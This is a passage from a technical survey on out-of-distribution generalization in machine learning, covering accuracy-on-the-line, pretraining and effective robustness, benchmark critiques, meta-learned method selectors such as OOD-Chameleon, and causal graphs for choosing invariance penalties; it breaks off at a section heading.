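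| Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) − (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) | ≤ (β/γσ) · √(2 log(2/δ) / d).

The right-hand side shrinks as d grows, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to the direction the classifier uses. This leaves a line with slope α/γ. If the slope is 0.7, a classifier with 90% accuracy on familiar data gets about 81.5% after the shift, and one with 95% gets about 87.5%.

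In the same model, the line can disappear if an adversary who knows the classifiers chooses the direction of the shift, so we should expect the default to fail there. A broken spurious correlation resembles this case because it affects exactly the features that ordinary training favours.

The linear relationship also breaks down if noise changes the shape of the clouds and not just their size. A penalty on large weights then becomes an effective robustness method, so the choice of method matters again. On CIFAR-10, Miller and colleagues found an R² of 0.93 when they added noise with the same covariance as the images, but only 0.44 when the noise was equal in all directions.

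They found the largest departure from the correlation on Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images from different hospitals. Among models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Averaging each model's results over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Strong data augmentation reduced it considerably, but ImageNet pretraining did not strengthen the correlation.

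### Effective robustness and pretraining

Effective robustness is a model's shifted accuracy minus the accuracy the line predicts. In the example with a slope of 0.7, a model with 90% familiar accuracy and 85% shifted accuracy has an effective robustness of 3.5 points. Broad pretraining could help by moving a model up the line or by lifting it above the line.

There is good evidence for starting from a pretrained model. In experiments by Miller and colleagues, models pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned (trained further on the task) were more accurate on both familiar and shifted data than models trained from scratch.

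The second effect depends on the task. On FMoW and the new CIFAR-10 test sets, fine-tuned models stayed on the same line as models trained from scratch, but on iWildCam they fell on a different line. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's varied camera angles may help a model deal with new wildlife cameras, whereas satellite images are all taken from directly overhead. If so, pretraining gives effective robustness when its data happen to cover the way the deployment data will differ.

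Data size alone does not seem to explain the effect. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) found that effective robustness grew with the size, diversity and difficulty of the pretraining data. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) cites work attributing CLIP's robustness to the distribution of its training data rather than its quantity.

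Andreassen and colleagues also found that effective robustness appeared during fine-tuning but vanished by the time training converged. This is a problem for the default view, because ordinary training to convergence removes part of what pretraining provided. A developer still has to decide how far to fine-tune, and accuracy on familiar data is a poor guide if it keeps rising while effective robustness falls.

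Benchmarks may also be misleading about what pretraining contributes. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) argues that tests of generalization should use models trained from scratch or with self-supervised pretraining, which uses no labels, instead of models with supervised pretraining. A developer who only wants an accurate model need not care where the accuracy comes from. But if a benchmark's test images resemble labelled pretraining images, its results will be a poor guide to accuracy under a shift that the pretraining data do not cover.

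### Averaging models instead of choosing one

A developer with several candidate models can combine them. An ensemble runs every model on each input and averages the predicted probabilities. Weight averaging instead merges the models' parameters into a single model, which takes no more compute to run than one of the originals. It works best when the models' parameters are close together, as they usually are for successive snapshots of one training run. A developer can also average the weights from before and after fine-tuning to try to keep some of the robustness that fine-tuning removes.

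On HyperAI's leaderboard for the Terra Incognita dataset, *Domain Generalization On Terraincognita*, a training method called GMDG scores 60.7% without weight averaging and 65.0% on the same network with SWAD, which averages weights over a stretch of training. MIRO, another training method, scores 64.3% with SWAD and that network. Adding SWAD to GMDG therefore improves the score by 4.3 points, while the two methods differ by 0.7 points when both use SWAD. This is only one dataset, and the leaderboard collects scores from separate papers.

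Averaging cancels errors that the models do not share. If three models are each right 80% of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time, but only 80% if they all err on the same inputs. Three models that all learned to judge cats and dogs by the background will mostly make the same mistakes, so averaging is least useful under the shift where ERM is weakest.

### When higher accuracy makes things worse

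Teney and colleagues found cases in which accuracy on shifted data falls as accuracy on familiar data rises, so the line relating the two does not always slope upwards. On Camelyon17, they took ten networks that differed only in their random seed and retrained the final layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. In nearly all cases, longer training raised accuracy on familiar data slightly and lowered accuracy on shifted data.

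The pattern became clearer when they added classifiers trained to rely on different features from one another. As accuracy on familiar data increased, accuracy on shifted data first rose and then fell. They also tested five other datasets without this special training and found that the two accuracies were inversely related, to varying extents, on four of them, including Waterbirds.

They explain the reversal with a linear regression that has stable and spurious features. Under their assumptions, adding a spurious feature lowers the error on familiar data and raises it on shifted data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show that noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can also make the relation negative.

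Earlier studies could easily have missed such cases, because tuning every model for accuracy on familiar data discards the models that would reveal a trade-off. When Teney and colleagues kept only their ordinary models trained for ten passes and pooled all the networks, the downward trend disappeared. The remaining models had similar accuracy on familiar data but very different accuracy on shifted data.

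Defenders of the default can reply that nobody knows how common these reversals are, as Teney and colleagues acknowledge. Teney and colleagues also note that the best published methods on Camelyon17 beat the highest accuracies in their experiments, on familiar data and on shifted data, so there is no fixed trade-off between the two. But those methods succeed by adding knowledge about the task, which ordinary training does not do.

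More data may not help if they have the same bias. A thousand more pictures of indoor cats and outdoor dogs would leave the background just as predictive of the label. Broad pretraining is more likely to help, because its data come from a different distribution.

### What the benchmarks leave out

Another objection concerns the tests themselves. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) concludes that most are. It derives the conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on spurious features, and shows that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets it audits show accuracy on the line. ERM's good results on these datasets are therefore weak evidence that it can cope when a spurious correlation no longer holds.

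FMoW and iWildCam partly support using one default, because they record real changes in time and place and weren't designed to produce a linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. If most shifts in practice are like these, the default will usually be a good choice. However, average results on other datasets are weak evidence for a developer who has reason to expect a harmful spurious correlation.

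A line can also hide failures within a single dataset. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets for subsets on which models with higher familiar accuracy tend to have lower shifted accuracy. Their procedure, OODSelect, selects examples to make the correlation between the two accuracies across models as low as possible. They chose the subset using one group of models and measured the correlation on another. The table gives the largest subset they found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

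| Dataset | Test examples | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments, toxic online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS, photographs from four collections | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
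| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the whole test set and −0.60 in the subset. Models with better overall results did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. Random subsets kept a strong positive correlation, and subsets of the most frequently misclassified images had a weak one, so the procedure was not just selecting difficult images.

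These shares weaken the case for the default less than they seem to. A correlation measures how consistently accuracy falls, but not by how much. If overall accuracy rises while accuracy on a subset containing 77% of the X-rays falls, then for each point lost on that subset, accuracy on the other 23% must rise by more than three points. The losses in the subset may therefore be fairly small.

The search also selects examples by their results, so a developer could not have defined the subset in advance. The category "Pleural Other" was only modestly more common in the subset than in the full test set (68% compared with 61%). The finding matters most to someone responsible for a particular group of patients, because a higher average does not make up for worse results in that group.

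### Large vision-language models

Most of this evidence concerns image classifiers with a fixed set of classes. Large vision-language models answer questions about images and are trained on very broad data, so a defender of the default might expect them to depend less on spurious correlations. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 15 such models in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*.

Yang, Lee and colleagues began with 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly in existing benchmarks. GPT-4o and human reviewers then looked for errors caused by a misleading association, such as an umbrella that suggests rain on a sunny day. For each candidate, the researchers generated images with and without the misleading feature. They kept the candidate only if the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more. This left 124 spurious correlations, each with one original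 question and ten synthetic images.

All 15 models did worse on the original questions than random guessing, which would score 40.7%. The best model scored 37.9%. OpenAI's o3 got 85.5% on ordinary questions, 50.0% on the synthetic images and 29.0% on the original questions. Broad training had not removed these models' reliance on spurious correlations.

The test set consists of one model's mistakes, however, so it cannot show how often such errors occur in ordinary use. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. The results do not contradict the advice to choose a stronger model. Across the 15 models, accuracy on ordinary questions correlates at about 0.79 with accuracy on the synthetic images. The correlation with accuracy on the original questions is only about 0.17, but selecting questions that GPT-4o got wrong lowers the scores of GPT-4o, one of the strongest models on ordinary questions.

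More recent models are still unevenly reliable. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, arranged in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

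Part of this drop is arithmetic, since a model with an independent 97% chance of success on each try would get four in a row right only about 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also built the families from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Even so, the result shows that a high average score does not guarantee stable behaviour under small changes to the input.

It does not show that a weaker model or a special training method would do better. The gap between solving a family at least once and solving it consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points across the 18 models, and the best models had small gaps. Results were similar on *EarthRecord* (2026), a test on satellite images, where requiring three correct runs out of three lowered the scores of the six leading models by 6.8 points on mapping questions and 2.4 points on questions computed from recorded variables.

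Even the choice of the strongest model can depend on the task. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, no model led on every ability. GPT-6 Astra, for example, trailed Qwen-3.8-Max on colour perception.

### Adding a correction to the default

If ordinary training (ERM) fails mainly on spurious correlations, a developer could add a standard correction for them. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, proposes one that needs no group labels. A network trained with ERM memorizes the exceptions to a spurious correlation, so its fit to them is fragile, and a fixed disturbance of the input changes its predictions for them far more often than for other examples. Kumar uses this difference to find the exceptions and rebalance the training data.

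On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true group labels. A developer could use this step routinely, but it depends on the training data containing some exceptions, such as outdoor cats or indoor dogs.

Yang, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen vision-language model on synthetic images from some of their spurious correlations and tested it on others. Its accuracy rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, which suggests that a model can learn to resist misleading features in general. However, the test covered only about 25 correlations, and overall performance fell by 14%. Whether the fine-tuning is worthwhile therefore depends on how often such features will mislead the model in deployment, and the developer does not know this.

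For data in tables, even the choice of basic model may depend on the shift. LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, is consistently among the best models on TALENT, a benchmark of 300 such datasets. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) compared LightGBM with a model that adds up smooth curves for single features and feature pairs. They held out a connected region of each of 40 regression datasets for testing. The smooth model's performance dropped significantly less than LightGBM's (p = 0.006). The test regions had been made deliberately hard by a search procedure, and they covered only diversity shift, so it remains unclear which model would lose less when a correlation breaks.

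## Learning to choose from past cases

Instead of relying on one default method, a developer could use whichever method did best on similar earlier datasets. Meta-learning trains a selector to make this choice. Each training example is a whole dataset, labelled with the methods that did well on it. Despite the no-free-lunch theorem, this can work if new shifts resemble past ones.

But past cases are scarce. *LLM-Driven Performance-Space Augmentation for Meta-learning-Based Algorithm Selection* (Zhu and Ler, 2026) cites a study of regression algorithms that had only 39 real datasets to learn from. Jiang and Teney avoided this shortage by generating the cases for OOD-Chameleon, the selector they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025.

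### Manufacturing the cases

Most of the image tasks come from CelebA, a dataset of face images labeled for 40 attributes. Jiang and Teney use four pairs of attributes, with one attribute as the class and the other as the nuisance, for example an open mouth as the class and lipstick as the nuisance. For each pair and each training set size (200, 500 or 1,000 images), they draw training sets with 60 combinations of shift, which makes 720 tasks. Half of the combinations mix all three kinds of shift, and half contain only one. Every test set has equal numbers of images from the four groups.

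Three degrees describe the shift. For cats and dogs photographed indoors and outdoors, with n training images in total, they are:

- **Spurious correlation:** d_sc = (indoor cats + outdoor dogs) / n
- **Label shift:** d_ls = (indoor cats + outdoor cats) / n
- **Covariate shift:** d_cs = (indoor cats + indoor dogs) / n

Values near 0 or 1 mean a severe shift, and 0.5 means none. In the 1,000 images with linked backgrounds, d_sc is (450 + 450) / 1,000 = 0.9, while d_ls and d_cs are both (450 + 50) / 1,000 = 0.5.

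To build a task, Jiang and Teney solve these equations in the other direction. Adding the three gives

indoor cats = n · (d_sc + d_ls + d_cs − 1) / 2,

and the other groups follow. If the degrees are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6, a set of 1,000 images needs 500 indoor cats, 100 outdoor cats, 100 indoor dogs and 300 outdoor dogs. Some combinations are impossible. If 90% of the images show cats and 90% have matching backgrounds, at least 80% must show indoor cats, so the share of indoor images cannot be 10%.

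### From descriptors to a recommendation

Jiang and Teney train five methods on every task: ERM, GroupDRO, oversampling, undersampling and logit adjustment. In the main experiments, they keep a pretrained ResNet18 or CLIP network fixed and train only a final linear layer. They use the same hyperparameters throughout because a developer would have no target data for tuning them.

They then mark a method as suitable for a task if its worst-group error is within five percentage points of the lowest. If the five methods have errors of 40%, 43%, 44%, 47% and 58%, the first three are suitable and the other two are not. This tolerance keeps the selector from learning differences that may be noise.

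The selector does not see the images themselves. Its input is a dataset descriptor containing the three degrees, the number of training examples, the input dimension (which varies only in a separate set of synthetic tasks) and the availability of the spurious feature, r. Availability measures how easily a model can pick up the attribute compared with the class. For images, Jiang and Teney estimate it from the pretrained network's internal representation, as

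r = (sum over classes of the average distance to the class centre) / (sum over attribute values of the average distance to the attribute centre).

A high r means that images with the same background lie close together compared with images of the same animal.

A small neural network maps the descriptor to five numbers p₁ to p₅, each an estimate of the probability that a method is suitable. With y_m = 1 for a suitable method and 0 for an unsuitable one, training minimizes the binary cross-entropy

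−Σ_m [ y_m log p_m + (1 − y_m) log(1 − p_m) ],

averaged over the tasks. For a new dataset, the developer computes the descriptor and trains only the method with the highest p_m. All the trial and error takes place beforehand, on the manufactured tasks.

### How much the selector gains

Jiang and Teney trained the selector on 80% of the CelebA tasks and tested it on the rest, as well as on the 129 cat and dog tasks, which use MetaShift photographs. The table gives average worst-group error in percent. The last row shows how much of the gap between the best fixed method and oracle selection the selector closed.

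| Choice of method | CelebA, ResNet18 | CelebA, CLIP | MetaShift, ResNet18 | MetaShift, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always ERM | 57.8 | 49.1 | 47.1 | 35.6 |
| Always GroupDRO | 52.5 | 45.7 | 45.0 | 33.4 |
| Always oversampling | 52.4 | 45.8 | 45.1 | 33.2 |
| Always logit adjustment | 53.1 | 41.4 | 40.5 | 28.0 |
| Always undersampling | 49.8 | 41.6 | 40.1 | 28.3 |
| OOD-Chameleon | 47.7 | 39.1 | 39.0 | 27.2 |
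| Oracle selection | 44.9 | 36.3 | 36.4 | 24.5 |
| Share of gap closed | 43% | 45% | 30% | 23% |

The selector beat every fixed method in all four settings, including on photographs from a dataset it had not seen, but the gains were modest. Undersampling every time came within 0.3 points of the best fixed method in each setting, and the selector beat it by 1.1 to 2.5 points.

On CelebA with ResNet18, the worst-group error was still 47.7% with the selector's choices and 44.9% with oracle selection, not far below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes. Some of the classes, such as "attractive" and "oval face", are probably hard to predict from a fixed network whatever the training method.

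Changing the model helped much more than changing the method. Replacing ResNet18 with CLIP lowered the error of the best fixed method by 8.4 points on CelebA and 12.1 points on MetaShift. Training all of ResNet18, instead of only its last layer, lowered the selector's error on CelebA from 47.7% to 34.8%. This supports the advice to start with a strong model, though a developer can also use a selector.

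The improvement on MetaShift also depends on the five-point tolerance. The selector's error with CLIP was 27.7% with a tolerance of zero and 27.8% with a tolerance of ten points. These settings reduce its lead over always using logit adjustment from 0.8 points to 0.3 and 0.2, respectively.

There is good evidence that the shift descriptors are useful. When Jiang and Teney replaced them with trivial properties of the dataset, the selector did about as well as the best fixed method in three of the four settings and 0.7 points better in the fourth. Most of the selector's advantage over fixed methods therefore comes from measuring how unbalanced the training data are.

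### The rules it learned

A decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the descriptor, did almost as well as the neural network. Its error was 48.1% on CelebA with ResNet18 and 39.4% with CLIP. Unlike the network's, its rules are easy to read:

| Imbalance in the training data | Few examples | More examples |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | ERM or oversampling | ERM or oversampling |
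| Severe | Logit adjustment | Undersampling or GroupDRO |

These rules fit how the methods work. Undersampling a set of 200 images with linked backgrounds (d_sc = 0.9) leaves only 40, or ten per group. Logit adjustment keeps all the data, so it has an advantage when the smallest groups are tiny.

A developer could apply the table without a selector, but "few" and "severe" have no fixed meaning outside these experiments, where the largest training sets had 1,000 images. The rules also vary with the pretrained network. A small tree fitted to the ResNet18 results used the number of examples, label shift and availability. The tree for CLIP used spurious correlation instead of the number of examples.

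Simpler selectors performed about as well as the best fixed method, slightly better with ResNet18 and slightly worse with CLIP. A linear selector had 49.6% error with ResNet18 and 42.1% with CLIP. A nearest-neighbour selector, which copies the answer from the most similar past tasks, had 49.3% and 41.5%. Jiang and Teney conclude that the relation between descriptors and methods is non-linear and that the neural network does more than memorize examples.

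The linear selector may have failed simply because a linear function of the degree cannot represent severity. Degrees of 0.1 and 0.9 are equally severe, but such a function cannot score both higher than 0.5. Nearest-neighbour selection also depends on how one scales the number of examples relative to the degrees. The tree's success suggests that the useful rules are fairly simple, though a model must be able to represent them.

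### When nobody has labelled the attribute

Computing d_sc, d_cs and r requires a record of the attribute for every training image. Developers often lack this record and may not know which attribute matters. As a substitute, Jiang and Teney clustered the images in each class by their internal representations and treated each cluster as an attribute value. The table shows how often the selector then picked a suitable method.

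| Source of attributes | CelebA, ResNet18 | CelebA, CLIP | MetaShift, ResNet18 | MetaShift, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 75.0% | 78.5% | 80.6% | 76.7% |
| Clusters | 73.2% | 72.0% | 83.4% | 72.6% |

The losses are small, and the clusters did better on MetaShift with ResNet18, but Jiang and Teney report only the share of suitable choices here, not the resulting worst-group error. A developer without labels would also have to run GroupDRO and group resampling on the clusters. If the clusters separate large dogs from small ones instead of indoor scenes from outdoor ones, balancing them will not remove the model's dependence on backgrounds.

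### A narrower question than the developer's

Because OOD-Chameleon targets worst-group error on balanced test sets, it does not have to predict the deployment distribution. The selector only needs to know how unbalanced the training data are, which the developer can measure in advance. This makes the problem much easier, but it assumes that the developer cares most about the worst group. If 90% of animals in deployment still appear against their usual background, a model that uses only the background will be right 90% of the time and will have higher average accuracy than a model that is 80% accurate in every group.

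Jiang and Teney also tried a selector for error averaged equally over the groups. It beat a single method chosen on the training tasks by only 0.6 to 0.8 points, compared with 3.4 to 4.5 points for worst-group error. Both comparisons use the same kind of baseline, which is weaker than the best fixed method in the first table. Choosing the method thus matters less to a developer who is not mainly concerned with the worst group.

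The tasks also cover few kinds of shift. Each has two classes and one attribute with two values, and covariate shift means only that one value is more common than the other. The descriptor does not represent fog, a new type of scanner or a background absent from the training data.

The choice of methods is similarly narrow, since all of them except ERM counteract imbalances between groups. Jiang and Teney chose them because they are reliable and need little tuning, but left out data augmentation, invariance penalties and test-time adaptation. The selector can pick a way to handle an imbalance, but it can't determine whether imbalance is the main problem.

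The least artificial test used OfficeHome, with pairs of objects in pairs of visual styles, such as pens and knives in clip art and paintings. Jiang and Teney kept the original numbers of images. With ResNet18, the selector's error was 17.9%, against 18.2% for a single method chosen on the training tasks and 14.8% for oracle selection. With CLIP, the corresponding errors were 13.5%, 14.4% and 11.4%. Jiang and Teney call evaluation on real-world shifts, such as those in the WILDS collection, a crucial next step.

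### Copying from the most similar benchmark

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, use existing benchmarks as the past cases instead. They observe that these benchmarks rank methods differently. In the published SubpopBench results, DFR is the best method on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++, a set of objects and animals in settings such as grass, rock and dim light. Averaging the two results would hide this difference, so Bell and colleagues look for the benchmark most like the new dataset.

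They measure similarity with a statistic K, the difficulty that a spurious correlation adds to a task. It compares two models, one trained with ERM and one trained with more weight on examples from small groups:

K = log [ P(worst-group labels | worst-group inputs, reweighted model) / P(worst-group labels | worst-group inputs, ERM model) ].

A high K means the reweighted model explains the worst group much better than ERM does, so relying on the spurious correlation makes predictions for that group much worse. A K near zero means reweighting makes little difference.

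Unlike OOD-Chameleon's d_sc, K depends on more than how often class and attribute occur together. On Waterbirds, K fell when Bell and colleagues added noise to the backgrounds, which made the spurious feature harder to use, and rose when they added noise to the birds. OOD-Chameleon uses its availability measure r for much the same purpose.

To choose a method, a developer computes K for the new dataset, finds the benchmark with the closest K and uses the method that did best on it. Bell and colleagues tested this on eight datasets against two fixed choices. One was always using GroupDRO, which had the best average over all benchmarks. The other was always using group resampling, which had the best average over the benchmarks they considered valid. They considered a benchmark valid if ERM failed on some of its groups, it separated good methods from bad ones, and its results agreed with those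 from benchmarks with similar K. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Closest benchmark | Method copied from it | Its accuracy | GroupDRO | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | CheXpert | Class-balanced loss | 87.4 | 87.2 | 85.4 |
| CheXpert | Citybirds | Reweighting | 74.0 | 71.8 | 74.2 |
| Citybirds | Waterbirds | LISA | 88.5 | 89.5 | 88.2 |
| Waterbirds | Citybirds | Reweighting | 86.7 | 84.8 | 85.6 |
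| Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | LISA | 71.1 | 70.8 | 71.0 |
| MetaShift | Colored MNIST | LISA | 72.3 | 75.9 | 80.0 |
| NICO++ | MetaShift | Resampling | 35.6 | 33.3 | 35.6 |
| Dollar Street | NICO++ | Focal loss | 59.3 | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| Average | | | 71.8 | 71.5 | 72.3 |

Copying from the closest benchmark was best or tied for best in five of the eight cases. But the gains were small, and there was a large loss on MetaShift, where the copied method reached 72.3%, against 75.9% for GroupDRO and 80.0% for resampling. Always resampling had a slightly higher average over all eight datasets than copying did.

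The MetaShift failure probably happened because there are too few benchmarks to guarantee a close match. MetaShift has a K of 0.18, and the closest benchmark, Colored MNIST, has a K of 0.80.

A matching K is not sufficient either. Bell and colleagues made Citybirds, a version of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, and both datasets have a K of 1.32. But the method that did best on Waterbirds did one point worse than GroupDRO on Citybirds. If near-identical datasets can have different winners, some of these rankings are too noisy to use for choosing a method.

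The procedure also requires more of the developer than OOD-Chameleon does, because computing K involves training two models and having labelled examples from the worst group. This still takes much less work than trying all 22 methods that Bell and colleagues compared.

### Do new cases resemble the old ones?

Jiang and Teney base their selector on the conjecture that, if the training tasks cover a wide enough range of shifts densely enough, the selector can learn a mapping from descriptors to methods that also works for new but related shifts within that range. They expect no guarantee outside that range.

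Their results support the conjecture for new images under familiar kinds of shift, since they built the MetaShift tasks the same way as the CelebA ones. A selector trained on sets of up to 1,000 images also picked a suitable method about 80% of the time for larger sets of 2,000 and 3,000. They did not test any kind of shift that was missing from the training tasks.

*MetaOOD* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that such learning can also work across methods of quite different types. Its selector chooses among 11 detectors that flag inputs from an unfamiliar distribution. A developer can use these detectors to decide when not to trust a model, but they do not make the model more accurate.

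MetaOOD turns short written descriptions of the datasets and detectors into vectors, from which an ensemble of decision trees predicts how well each detector will do. Over 24 test pairs of familiar and unfamiliar data, its choices had a better average rank than those of 11 alternatives. These included always using the detector with the best past average (p = 0.018) and using the detector that did best on the most similar past dataset (p = 0.0004). GPT-4o mini, which chose from the descriptions alone, always picked Openmax, the best detector overall, and ranked among the top three selectors.

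But MetaOOD needs a description of the unfamiliar data, which a developer facing an unseen shift does not have, as well as one of the familiar data. Qin and colleagues say that no test dataset appeared in training, yet their lists of training and test datasets both include Textures, a set of surface patterns. They acknowledge that the selector may do poorly when it lacks similar past data, and suggest that a future version should be able to answer "I do not know".

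Researchers have tested transfer more severely in black-box optimization, where an algorithm searches for the lowest value of a function that it can evaluate but not inspect. In *Evaluating Real-World Generalizability of Algorithm Selection Models*, Cenikj, Tuba and colleagues (2026) trained selectors on one of four collections of problems and tested them on the others. Two collections were standard mathematical benchmarks, and the other two came from robot movement and drone path planning.

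On problems with six variables, most selectors did no better on a new collection than a baseline that did not use the problem's features. Exceptions included transfer from one of the mathematical benchmarks to drone paths. Selectors trained on a collection with one dominant algorithm mostly learned to recommend that algorithm. When Cenikj and colleagues merged all four collections for training and testing, every selector beat the baseline. This fits the conjecture, since the merged training set covered the kinds of problem in the test set.

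A selector can also succeed on familiar cases for the wrong reason. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, trained a model to predict which of two optimization algorithms would do better. Both algorithms use only the order of a function's values, so stretching the values without changing their order does not change how either performs. Yet this stretching reduced the share of variation that the model explained (R²) from 0.85 to 0.23. A model restricted to features that stretching does not change had an R² of 0.45 both before and after.

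OOD-Chameleon's selector could use a similar shortcut. CelebA supplied only four pairs of class and attribute, and each pair probably has its own typical availability r, so the selector could use r to identify the pair and choose the method that had done well on it. The transfer to MetaShift shows that the selector learned more than this, but it closed a smaller share of the gap there, as one would expect if part of its success on CelebA came from identifying familiar pairs.

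More varied training cases may help. Zhu and Ler used a language model to generate 730 synthetic datasets and added them to 42 real ones. This improved their selector for regression algorithms, especially when the new datasets covered the range of possible results evenly rather than clustering around the hardest cases to decide. The result favours dense, even coverage, which Jiang and Teney also aim for. However, neither study establishes that manufactured datasets cover the shifts that occur in practice.

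More past cases cannot help if the descriptor omits the information that determines the best choice. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) trains a selector that uses a summary of the new environment's data to choose which input variables to use. In its simulations, a disturbance to either of two variables can change the summary in the same way. Keeping one of the variables is better in the first case, and dropping it is better in the second if the disturbance is large, but a selector given only the summary must make the same choice in both.

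### Agents that choose by experiment

Another way to choose a method is to have an AI agent write and test many training procedures on the new dataset, instead of predicting the best method from a descriptor. Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *FML-bench*, compared six research agents, all running GPT-5.4, on 18 machine-learning tasks. Two of the tasks were to improve on ERM in DomainBed. Each agent could run 100 experiments and saw only validation scores. Zou and colleagues then tested the version with the best validation score on separate data, and repeated the process three times.

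On Colored MNIST, where ERM scored 28.7%, the agents' average gains ranged from 6.7 to 24.5 points. The largest average gain brings accuracy to about 53%, only slightly better than guessing between two classes. Its standard deviation over the three runs was 18 points. On OfficeHome, where ERM scored 86.3%, average gains ranged from 0.5 to 1.4 points. Zou and colleagues counted any result below ERM as a gain of zero, which slightly inflates these averages.

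The agents are not limited to a fixed list of methods, and they do not need a collection of past tasks or attribute labels. But they do need validation data on which models with the right behaviour score higher. If backgrounds are linked to labels in the same way in an agent's training and validation images, 100 experiments may only help it find a model that is better at predicting labels from backgrounds.

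## Deriving the choice from how the data arise

A third way to choose a method is to consider how the data arose. A developer who knows that people mostly photograph their cats indoors can infer that the link between cats and sofas may not hold elsewhere, and can pick a method that doesn't rely on it. This approach requires no target data or collection of past cases, but it requires assumptions about causes, which researchers usually write down as a causal graph.

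### Causal graphs and conditional independence

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Two variables A and B are independent if knowing one gives no information about the other. They are conditionally independent given a third variable C, written A ⊥ B | C, if this holds once C is known.

The arrows determine which independences to expect:

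- **Chain.** If an animal's shape determines its label and the label determines the background, shape helps to predict the background. Once the label is known, shape adds nothing.
- **Common cause.** If a hospital's location affects both its equipment and its patients, the two are correlated, but not among hospitals in the same location.
- **Common effect.** A flat battery and an empty tank may be unrelated, but both stop a car from starting. If the car won't start and the battery is fine, an empty tank becomes more likely. Knowing the effect makes its causes dependent.

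### Four relations between attribute and label

In *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022) use these rules to work out which invariance penalty suits a dataset. They assume that the input X arises from causal features X_c, which determine the label Y up to noise, and nuisance attributes A, which do not affect Y. The environment E is the source of each example. They also assume that P(Y|X_c) stays fixed across environments, while P(A|Y) may change.

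A network receives only X, so it cannot select X_c directly. But the graph implies certain independences for X_c, and a penalty can push the network's internal representation φ(X) to satisfy the same ones. Which ones apply depends on how the attribute relates to the label:

| Relation of attribute to label | Example | X_c ⊥ A | X_c ⊥ A given Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Differences in slide staining between hospitals (Camelyon17) | Yes | Yes |
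| Caused by the label | Background chosen to match the bird (Waterbirds) | No | Yes |
| Confounded (a common cause) | Demographic groups linked to toxic comments (CivilComments) | Yes | No |
| Linked by selection | Background, if an editor mostly keeps indoor cats and outdoor dogs | No | Yes |

Kaur and colleagues sort existing methods by the constraint they impose, treating the environment as the attribute. MMD, DANN and CORAL make the representation's distribution similar in every environment (φ ⊥ E). C-MMD and CDANN do this separately within each class (φ ⊥ E | Y). IRM and VREx aim for Y ⊥ E | φ, which means that the label probabilities for a given representation are the same in every environment.

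### Why no single constraint is always right

The proof that no fixed constraint works for every shift has two steps. The first shows that a model's expected loss can stay the same across all the distributions the graph allows only if the model satisfies the constraints that X_c satisfies. Any function of X_c alone satisfies them, so a model that breaks one must be using A. Its loss then changes when the pairing of A with Y changes, even if the overall frequencies of both stay the same. The second step shows, by comparing the constraints for the four relations, that none holds for all of them.

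In the training set with linked backgrounds, which is an example of the causal case, most indoor animals are cats. An unconditional penalty pushes representations to have the same distribution indoors and outdoors, so it removes information about the animal. The class-conditional penalty does not remove this information, because it compares images within a class, and indoor and outdoor cats have the same shapes.

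An example adapted from *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the confounded case. The task is to predict whether readers will mark a product review as helpful, which they do if it is well written or about a book. Half of all reviews are well written and half are about books, and these two properties are independent. A review is cheerful exactly when it is about a book.

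Half of the cheerful reviews and half of the gloomy ones are well written, so writing quality and tone are independent. Among the helpful reviews, though, all the gloomy ones are well written, compared with half of the cheerful ones. Of the two penalties, only the class-conditional one would therefore penalize the model for detecting good writing.

This gives a theoretical reason for the mixed benchmark results. But the theorem only shows that a fixed constraint must fail on some dataset, not how much accuracy it will lose on a particular one.

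### CACM and its results

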